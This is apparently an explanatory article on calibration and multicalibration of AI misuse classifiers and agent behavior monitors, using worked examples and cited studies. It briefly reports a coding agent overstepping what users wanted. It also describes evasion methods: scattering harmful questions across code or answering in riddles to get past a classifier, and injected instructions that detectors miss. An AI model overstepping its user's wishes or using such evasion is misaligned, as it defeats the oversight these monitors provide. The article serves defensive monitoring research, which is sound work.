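# Multicalibration and subgroup reliability in AI misuse classifiers and behavior monitors

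## Monitor scores, base rates and calibration

Companies that offer large language models run monitors alongside them. These are automated systems that score an AI's inputs, outputs or actions for misuse (a user seeking help with something harmful) or misbehavior (the AI itself doing something it should not). Operators tend to read the score as the probability that the input is a true case. That reading is accurate only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the inputs that score 0.3 are true cases, and likewise for other scores. A monitor can be calibrated over its traffic as a whole but miscalibrated for one language, topic or type of task, so some researchers ask for multicalibration, which is calibration within many overlapping groups of inputs at once.

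### Kinds of monitor

A misuse classifier scores user requests or model responses for harmful use. Published classifiers are often called guard models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes their usual design. A language model reads the user's message, with or without the response, and gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. If the verdict is unsafe, the model also names a category of harm.

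What a classifier reads affects how easily attackers can evade it. An earlier Anthropic system checked requests and responses separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across the functions of a codebase, or by having the model answer in riddles that looked innocent without the question. The replacement system reads each response together with its request, and paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities in it about half as often per attempt.

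A behavior monitor scores what an AI system does. Anthropic runs one in Claude Code, its programming agent, and explains the design in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, the commands by which the agent acts on a computer. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve something, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. By contrast, OpenAI monitors the full record of its GPT-6 Astra model's work during internal use, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

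An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, rather than text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each token, a word or piece of a word. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of one mid-sized model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A probe can look for misuse or for misbehavior. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token of both the user's requests and the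 agent's work.

An operator acts on a score by setting a threshold above which the system blocks the input, flags it or sends it to a human. Many operators run a monitor that uses little compute first, followed by one that uses more. In the production version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Based on the combined score, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries during a month on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. Inputs below the lower one pass, inputs above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies those in between.

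Systems also differ in how they respond to an alarm. In Claude Code, a blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and hands over to a human. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the company's misbehavior monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before it continues, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

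### Error rates and base rates

At a given threshold, a monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of true cases it fails to flag. Anthropic found that the Claude Code monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

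How often a flag is right depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are true cases. For serious misuse, the base rate is probably tiny. In an invented but plausible example, 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are misuse, and a monitor catches 90% of the misuse with a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
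| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor flags 10,089 conversations, and 90 of those flags (under 1%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to about 0.009%.

On a test set in which half the conversations are misuse, about 99% of the same monitor's flags are right. Most published data are closer to this test set than to real traffic in their share of harmful content. In the test data of Alfano and colleagues, about a fifth of the scored passages are harmful. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, while assuming that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Developers know about this gap. When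 Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, reasoning that real attacks are rare.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check will raise at least one false alarm on 40% of harmless tasks over ten independent checks. By the same calculation, a 0.4% rate gives a session with a hundred checked actions a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. This is why Anthropic lets the agent continue after a denial.

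### Ranking and calibration

Papers on monitors most often report a figure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the true case and S⁻ is the score of the harmless input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if all scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them (0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01) does not change it.

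A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm either, because it averages over all thresholds, and most of them would flag far too much traffic. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in a web page or file the agent has just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao treats this result as under-supported because the minimum set in advance was 40 true cases, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to chance. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Some researchers therefore measure only the part of the curve that an operator could use. Cunningham and colleagues look at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced logarithmically.

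Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A monitor is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

Pr(true case | score = p) = p

Calibration is a separate property from ranking. Suppose a monitor gives every one of the million conversations above a score of 0.0001. It is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 0.01% of those conversations are misuse, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a reviewer using its scores would do no better than picking conversations at random. Conversely, squaring the scores of a calibrated monitor destroys its calibration but leaves its ranking unchanged.

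The standard summary of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. With finite data hardly any two inputs share exactly the same score, so the analyst sorts the scores into M bins, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compares the average score in each bin with the observed rate of true cases:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |rateₘ − scoreₘ|

where nₘ is the number of inputs in bin m, N is the total, rateₘ is the share of true cases in the bin and scoreₘ is the bin's average score. If a bin holds a tenth of all inputs, with an average score of 0.85 and a true-case rate of 0.60, it adds 0.025 to the total. Liu and colleagues use a close variant, which compares a guard model's confidence in whichever verdict it gave, safe or unsafe, with how often that verdict was correct.

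The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise. Lower values are better. Unlike ECE, it measures how well the monitor separates true cases from other inputs as well as how well it is calibrated.

Both measures can mislead when true cases are rare. The useless monitor that always outputs 0.0001 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.0000999, which both look very good. A calibrated version of the monitor in the table would give each flagged conversation a score of 0.0089 and every other conversation a score of about 0.00001. This monitor catches 90% of the misuse, but its Brier score is 0.0000992, less than 1% better than the constant monitor's. The difference is small because nearly all of the average comes from the rare true cases, and even the true cases that are flagged get very low scores.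 A Brier score from real traffic is therefore hard to interpret without the constant monitor's score for comparison.

### What a probability is for

A ranking is enough for some purposes. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of weak models monitoring stronger ones, human auditors review only the 1% of cases with the highest suspicion scores, so any scale that puts the worst cases on top would work equally well. But a ranking doesn't show how many true cases the auditors should expect to find, or how many are in the other 99%. Calibrated scores provide these estimates because their sum is the expected number of true cases. For example, 10,089 conversations scored at 0.0089 each should contain about 90. A manager could use such sums to decide whether the next reviewer should work on suspected cyberattacks or suspected fraud, even if different monitors score the two queues.

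Probabilities also make it possible to set a threshold based on the relative harm of missed cases and false flags. If missing a true case does a thousand times as much harm as a false flag, then flagging makes sense whenever the probability of a true case exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about one in a thousand cases scored 0.001 is a true case.

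The third use is combining monitors, which engineers can do to some extent without calibration. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final score for an escalated exchange is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's (a logit is the logarithm of the odds). Cunningham and colleagues found in earlier tests that such blends let fewer attacks through than either monitor alone. But the weights are specific to that pair. If a replacement classifier tends to give more extreme scores, the old weights will count it too heavily. If both monitors were calibrated, the same logit would mean the same odds from either one, though the weights would still need some fitting because the two monitors may be picking up the same signs.

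Few monitors come with evidence that their scores are probabilities. A guard model's score is typically the probability that its underlying language model assigns to "unsafe" as the next token, rescaled so that the values for "unsafe" and "safe" add up to 1. This score has not necessarily been compared with how often such inputs are unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that three widely used guard models, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions on one test set with 90% to 100% confidence. The researchers excluded commercial moderation services from the study because those scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". Other monitors produce a rating. The language models that Alfano and colleagues compared with their probe rate each passage's harmfulness as a whole number from 0 to 100. *Back to Basics* uses a prompt that tells the monitor to be "well-calibrated",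 but the monitor's calibration would still need to be checked.

A monitor's scores can also be distorted when misuse is more common in its training data than in deployment. For example, a monitor might be perfectly calibrated on a dataset in which half the conversations are harmful, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a conversation is harmful. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse in deployment, and harmful and harmless conversations each look just as they did in training, those odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a 0.09% chance of misuse. A developer who knows the base rate can correct this by multiplying the odds by a single factor, but often no one knows the base rate.

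In much of the monitoring literature, to "calibrate" a monitor means to pick the threshold that gives a chosen false-positive rate on some reference data. The scores themselves can still be arbitrary numbers. Alfano and colleagues calibrated their probe in this sense, so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. It flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in similar test data, but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions from a separate collection of ordinary coding work, a rate about ten times lower. Probabilities can also be accurate on average but wrong for a particular kind of input, so an operator who has only checked a monitor's scores against overall observed rates does not yet know whether they hold for the kind of input being monitored.

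## How a calibrated monitor can be wrong about particular kinds of input

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a misuse classifier gives a score of 0.30 to 1,000 conversations, half about chemistry and half about computer security. Overall, 300 are misuse, so the score is calibrated, but most of the misuse is in computer security.

| Topic | Conversations | Score | Misuse | True rate | Score minus rate |
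|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 500 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Computer security | 500 | 0.30 | 250 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.30 | 300 | 0.30 | 0 |

The two topics are equally common, so the errors cancel and the overall ECE is zero. The Brier score of 0.21 also looks unremarkable, unless someone knows that scores of 0.10 and 0.50 would have lowered it to 0.17.

A reviewer with time to read 500 of these conversations has no reason to prefer either topic, and would find about 150 cases of misuse in a random selection. Reading only the computer security conversations would turn up 250. The problem also affects automatic decisions. Suppose a false flag does one unit of harm and a missed case of misuse does four. The threshold should then be 1 in 5, so an operator who trusts the score will flag all 1,000 conversations. This causes 700 units of harm, compared with 1,200 for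 flagging nothing. But for the chemistry conversations alone, flagging everything causes 450 units of harm, compared with 200 for flagging nothing.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a guide to clinical prediction models, gives a similar example from medicine. A calibrated model leads to better decisions overall than treating everyone or no one, but it does worse than treating no one for men and worse than treating everyone for women.

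Real predictors can have errors that cancel in this way. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct. They had already corrected its scores topic by topic. Among computer security answers with 70% to 80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model had considered several plausible answers in its chain of thought, compared with 90.6% when it had not, even though average confidence was about 76% in both cases. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it is probably starker than most.

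How often this happens depends on the model and the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for it in the confidence scores of twelve language models on four benchmarks, without choosing groups in advance. Their method learns which inputs tend to have similar errors and then averages the errors of neighboring inputs. They first tried it on artificial data with three clusters, in which a score of 0.5 corresponded to a true probability of 0.27, 0.50 or 0.73 depending on the cluster. A standard calibration chart of all the data looked nearly perfect, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. On the real benchmarks, errors often varied with the kind of input, though some models had much the same bias throughout a benchmark, which an overall check would have caught.

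### Two conditions on groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to address this weakness of overall calibration. They were concerned with fairness in predictions about people. For example, a lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn away members who were very likely to repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration in every group that a specified set of simple rules can pick out, including groups within the community.

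The definitions need a little notation. Let s(x) be the monitor's score for input x, and let y be 1 if the input is a true case and 0 if it is not. G is a list of groups. Groups may overlap, so a Korean conversation about chemistry belongs to both the Korean group and the chemistry group. The tolerance α is the largest error that the definition allows. A monitor is multiaccurate for G if, for every group g in G,

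|E[s(x) − y | x in g]| ≤ α

where E stands for the average. In other words, the average score in each group has to be within α of the group's rate of true cases. A monitor is multicalibrated for G if, for every group g in G and every score v that the monitor gives,

|Pr(y = 1 | x in g, s(x) = v) − v| ≤ α

With a tolerance α of 0.05, between 25% and 35% of the chemistry conversations that score 0.30 must be misuse, and the misuse rate for every other combination of group and score must also be within 0.05 of the score. The classifier in the table fails both conditions unless α is at least 0.20.

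Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt a fraction α of each group from the multicalibration condition, because some scores occur too rarely within a group to check. A monitor that is multicalibrated in their sense is also multiaccurate, with at most twice the tolerance. They called this weaker condition "accurate in expectation".

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, gave multiaccuracy its present name and set the tolerance differently. For yes-or-no groups, their condition amounts to

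|E[g(x) · (s(x) − y)]| ≤ α

where g(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, and the average runs over all inputs. A group that makes up a share μ of the inputs can therefore be off by as much as α/μ, which makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If α is 0.01, a group with half of the traffic can be off by 0.02, but a group with 2% of the traffic can be off by 0.50.

Other papers combine the errors at different score levels into one number for each group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) weights the absolute error at each score by the share of all inputs that are in the group and have that score, adds up the results, and reports the total for the worst group. Fedorova and colleagues square the errors instead, and divide the tolerance by the group's share of the inputs. The same value of α can therefore mean very different guarantees in different papers.

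### Right on average, wrong at every score

A monitor can be multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. Suppose that half of all agent tasks get a score of 0.2 and the other half get 0.8, while the true rates are 0.4 and 0.6. The average score and the overall rate are both 0.5, so the monitor is right on average for agent tasks. But it is overconfident in both directions, since the low score is 0.2 too low and the high score is 0.2 too high.

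Also checking overall calibration might not expose the problem. Suppose the monitor also scores an equal number of chat conversations, again giving scores of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, and these scores are not extreme enough.

| | True rate at score 0.2 | True rate at score 0.8 | Average score | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chat conversations | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
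| Both | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This monitor is perfectly calibrated overall and exactly multiaccurate for both groups, yet at every score it is off by 0.20 in both groups.

Whether this matters depends on how the operator uses the scores. Adding them up will correctly predict how many true cases reviewers will find in the agent queue. But an operator who blocks everything above 0.7 will expect one block in five to be wrong, when among agent tasks it will be two in five. Multiaccuracy may therefore be enough for planning a team's workload, but blocking at a threshold requires scores that are accurate near that threshold.

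Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, study calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy with overall calibration. They prove that scores that are only multiaccurate can contain no usable information about the true labels, even when some rule in the chosen class has a correlation of 1/2 with those labels (for a yes-or-no rule, this means being right 75% of the time). If the scores are also calibrated overall, predicting "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it does at least as well as the best rule in the class.

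This is a strong result for a condition that is relatively easy to meet. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that developers can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy with standard regression and calibration software, which is not true of full multicalibration. But the result is less useful for monitors. When misuse is very rare, a rule that calls everything harmless is right nearly all the time, and operators usually need to act on probabilities far below 0.5. Calibrated multiaccuracy also still allows the errors in the table above.

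### Combinations of features

Both conditions depend on which groups are on the list. A developer who checks each language and each topic separately can miss errors in their combinations. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.30 to every conversation in two languages and two topics, and the four combinations are equally common. Their true misuse rates are as follows.

| | Chemistry | Computer security | Both topics |
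|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Korean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both languages | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the listed groups are English, Korean, chemistry and computer security, the monitor is multicalibrated with a tolerance of zero, because its score is right on average for each group. The score is still wrong for every combination of language and topic. It is too low by 0.20 for English chemistry and Korean computer security, and too high by 0.20 for English computer security and Korean chemistry.

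*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern in a classifier that gives a positive result only to black men and white women. In a population where race and gender are independent and evenly split, half of each race and half of each gender get a positive result, but no black women do. Kearns and colleagues found similar failures in subgroups when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

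Adding the combinations to the list is the obvious remedy, but their number grows quickly. Twenty languages and fifty topics make 1,000 pairs, and splitting those by ten types of task makes 10,000 groups, many of them nearly empty. Fedorova and colleagues note that if every distinct input were its own group, a multicalibrated predictor would have to give the exact probability for every input. No one can learn that from a limited sample, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require calibration only for groups that are large enough and that a fairly simple rule can identify, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. A claim that a monitor is multicalibrated therefore means little without the list of groups.

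### Errors that get diluted

Errors in the same direction don't cancel, but they can still have little effect on an average if the inputs they affect are rare. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a classifier of toxic comments that had an overall ECE of 0.013. About 91% of the test comments mentioned no identity group, and their ECE was 0.010. For comments that mentioned one of eight identity groups, it ranged from 0.039 (women) to 0.144 (Jewish people). Because these comments were so rare, an error of 0.10 on all of them would add less than 0.01 to the overall ECE.

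Some of the difference Surana found is probably noise. Chance variation inflates ECE in small samples, and the groups had only 83 to 566 comments each. Surana's confidence intervals exclude zero for all eight groups, but the method used to calculate them does not correct for this inflation.

Dilution is most severe for misuse itself, because true cases are so rare. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) quantifies this for prompt-injection detectors, which are monitors that look for instructions planted in text that a model will read. Biswas proves that if a detector gives m attacks among N inputs a score close to zero, these misses add at most m/N to the pooled ECE, the ECE over all inputs.

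Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over all N inputs. A missed attack changes the number of true cases in its bin by one, so each miss can change the ECE by at most 1/N. If a classifier gave near-zero scores to all 100 cases of misuse among a million conversations, the misses would add at most 0.0001 to the ECE. *Beyond ECE* (2026) reports a related result, that one or a few confident errors can leave ECE below 1/N while the paper's own measure of risk grows without limit.

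Biswas's main example is the larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 detector. The test set contained 778 harmless emails and tables, plus 60 documents with an added instruction that promoted a scam or misinformation. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 across the whole test set, which Biswas considers low enough to pass a standard calibration audit, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone.

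The pooled ECE of 0.062 is worse than it looks. Attacks make up 60 of the 838 documents, so a useless monitor that scored every document zero would have an ECE of 0.072, only slightly higher. The proposition about dilution is still correct, and in real traffic, where attacks are much rarer than 7%, the useless monitor's pooled ECE would be much closer to zero.

### Why groups cannot depend on the answer

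"All attacks" is not an admissible group for multiaccuracy or multicalibration, because membership depends on the answer that the monitor is meant to predict, and even an ideal monitor would fail on such a group. The figure of 0.907 for attacks therefore does not show that Prompt-Guard-2 is badly miscalibrated for a group in this sense.

Every attack has an outcome of 1, so the error on attacks alone is 1 minus their average score. An error of 0.907 means the attacks had an average score of 0.093. The error would be zero only if the monitor gave every attack a score of 1, and a calibrated monitor could do that only if it could identify every attack with certainty.

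The chemistry and computer security example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a developer corrects the classifier so that chemistry conversations get 0.10 and computer security conversations get 0.50. The scores are now exactly right for both topics. Of the 300 cases of misuse, 50 have a score of 0.10 and 250 have a score of 0.50, so their average score is 0.43 and the error on misuse alone is 0.57. If topic is the only thing that the classifier can see, no honest scores could do better. In general, for any calibrated monitor,

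average score of true cases = E[s(x)²] / E[s(x)]

because a fraction v of the inputs with score v are true cases. The ratio is 1 only if every score is either 0 or 1.

A calibrated monitor can do extremely badly by this measure when true cases are rare. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the calibrated score for a flagged conversation was 0.0089, so the error on misuse alone would be about 0.99. In Biswas's test, a monitor that gave every document a score of 0.072, the share of attacks, would have a pooled ECE of zero but an error of 0.928 on attacks. Prompt-Guard-2's error of 0.907 on attacks is only slightly better, yet it separated attacks from harmless documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.894. At its very low threshold of 0.004, it caught 47 of the 60 attacks and flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents.

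Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in city A and a 20% chance for each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two days in B, so the forecasts were accurate. The mayor of A could still complain that the forecaster gave A's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than B's equally sunny days, but no one could have known in advance which days in A would be sunny. Kearns and colleagues similarly observe that any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group of people it misclassified, if that group can be defined afterwards.

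Judging forecasts only on cases with a particular outcome can favor bad forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, compared a perfect forecast, which used all the information available, with one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. On only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Similarly, a developer could minimize a monitor's error on attacks alone by giving every input a score of 1.

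*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to explain why evaluators should group cases by forecast and then look at the outcomes. If they instead select the products that sold nothing on a given day, the forecasts will always look too high, because forecast sales are never below zero. Multicalibration follows this advice by grouping inputs by score and by features that are available when the monitor runs.

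This rules out groups such as "malicious users" or "conversations that reviewers later confirmed as misuse". It allows groups based on the language of a request, its topic, or whether it contains code. A group can also depend on the chain of thought if the monitor has access to it. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, and formed groups from the answers. Developers can also use labels to search for groups. In Kim and colleagues' method, the auditor learns from labeled examples where the scores are wrong, but the rule it produces needs only the input.

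For a prompt-injection detector, one suitable group is documents that contain an embedded instruction. The instruction is visible, but it may not be an attack, since many emails ask the reader to do something harmless. Biswas ran into this problem in an early version of the test, which counted embedded requests to do things like recommend a book as attacks. The detectors gave these requests low scores, arguably correctly, and so seemed to miss more attacks than they did.

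Biswas then removed the harmless requests from the data, so every document with an added instruction in the final test set is an attack. A detector that could recognize added instructions should have given those documents scores close to 1, so the average of 0.093 is evidence of a weakness on this test set. But it doesn't show how far off the scores would be in real traffic, where many embedded instructions are harmless. An average of 0.093 would be about right if 9% of documents with embedded instructions were attacks, but far too low if 90% were. To find out, an operator would have to label a sample of all documents with embedded instructions, including the harmless ones.

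## Measured reliability of misuse classifiers and behavior monitors

Researchers have published many error rates for monitors but few measurements of calibration. Most of the calibration studies compare benchmarks, which differ in several ways at once.

### Calibration across benchmarks

In 2024 Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on user prompts, 14.4%, but this ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across benchmarks. The table compares WildGuard with Llama-Guard, an older model from Meta. The ECE figures are percentages, and the last column shows WildGuard after an adjustment the researchers tried.

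| Benchmark | Prompts | Share harmful | Llama-Guard | WildGuard | WildGuard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 2,853 | 13% | 11.0 | 19.8 | 39.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 9.0 | 33.8 | 58.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 1,725 | 44% | 28.6 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 20.5 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| Aegis | 359 | 65% | 29.6 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 32.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
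| HarmBench | 239 | 100% | 68.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 |

Much of the variation seems to come from the share of harmful prompts. Two of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a program that called every input unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on them. The same program would have an ECE of 69% on OpenAI Moderation. WildGuard's ECE of 4.4% is therefore weak evidence about its calibration, for the same reason that the error on attacks alone was weak evidence in *Confidently Wrong*. As the share of harmful prompts rises, Llama-Guard's ECE mostly rises and WildGuard's mostly falls, probably because Llama-Guard tends to label prompts safe and WildGuard tends to label them unsafe.

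Liu and colleagues gave each model a blank input, recorded its bias toward "safe" or "unsafe", and corrected all its other scores for that bias. WildGuard gave the blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 for every prompt. This cut the ECE almost to zero on the two benchmarks with only harmful prompts, but nearly doubled it on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless.

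The share of harmful prompts doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration error between benchmarks. XSTest and WildGuardMix are both 44% harmful, but WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest and 19.7% on WildGuardMix. WildGuard may be worse calibrated for the kinds of prompt in WildGuardMix. The benchmarks also have different labeling policies, so the same prompt might count as harmful in one and harmless in another, in which case no single score could be right for both.

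One of the comparisons comes closer to testing calibration within groups. Liu and colleagues split a set of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by the language model that wrote them. An operator knows which model it is running, so this is a legitimate way to define groups. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for responses from Koala. There were only about 60 responses from each model, so both figures are rough, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

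Some newer guard models have lower average errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, introduced LLaDA-Guard, which works differently from a model that predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". It hides some of the words in a text and estimates how likely those words would be if the text were unsafe, then does the same on the assumption that the text is safe. The difference gives a score,

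s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

which the model converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. An operator whose traffic is almost all harmless would therefore have to correct the probabilities for the base rate before using them.

LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.0951 for Llama Guard 3, 0.1091 for WildGuard and 0.1384 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard's ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.160 across the benchmarks, and it had the lowest ECE of the 13 models on only one.

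The average also depends on which benchmarks Lek and colleagues included. One of them, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard did badly on it, with an ECE of 0.238 against 0.151 for LLaDA-Guard. Without PHTest, the averages would be 0.088 for WildGuard and 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard, which would halve LLaDA-Guard's lead.

ECE figures from different papers are also not directly comparable. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 0.206 for WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation, while Liu and colleagues report 0.338 for the same model on nominally the same benchmark. Differences in prompt templates or data preparation could explain the gap.

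### Error rates by language and dialect

Studies of language and dialect mostly report error rates, which can differ between groups even when every score is correct. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor scores 1,000 conversations in each of two languages. It gives only two scores, 0.1 and 0.9, and flags every conversation that scores 0.9.

| | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.1 | Misuse | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
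|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 500 | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| Korean | 100 | 900 | 180 | 50% | 1.2% |

The monitor misses half of the Korean misuse and only a tenth of the English misuse, because more of the Korean misuse is hard to recognize. This is a problem for anyone relying on the monitor in Korean, but recalibrating its scores would not help, because they are already calibrated. A miscalibrated monitor could still have the same error rates in both languages.

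*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) measured error rates and AUROC, but not calibration, for five open systems in eleven languages. It used HateCheck and its multilingual version, collections of short test statements that native speakers wrote or checked. Some are harmless but resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Others are hateful but contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows results for two guard models in four of the languages. The Hindi statements are in Latin letters, like much informal Hindi online.

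| | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models flagged the fewest harmless statements in Hindi, but they also missed the most hateful statements in that language. Measuring only false positives would therefore wrongly suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard did badly on both measures in Arabic, even though Arabic is one of its 17 training languages.

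Sabadin and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the one in the table. The larger version's AUROC was much higher in nine languages, averaging 0.81 against 0.65. It was little better in Arabic, at 0.59 against 0.55, and no better in Hindi, where both versions scored 0.54, close to guessing.

Developers built these guard models to judge requests to an AI, so hate speech is outside their intended task. All three researchers also work for or advise Tuteliq, which sells the kind of system they favor in the paper. However, the models and test statements are public, so others can check the results.

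One of the other systems, a toxicity classifier, does seem to be miscalibrated. It barely separated hateful from harmless statements in French or Portuguese, yet the typical harmless statement scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. The mix of hateful and harmless statements is nearly the same in both languages, so the two sets of scores probably can't both be calibrated.

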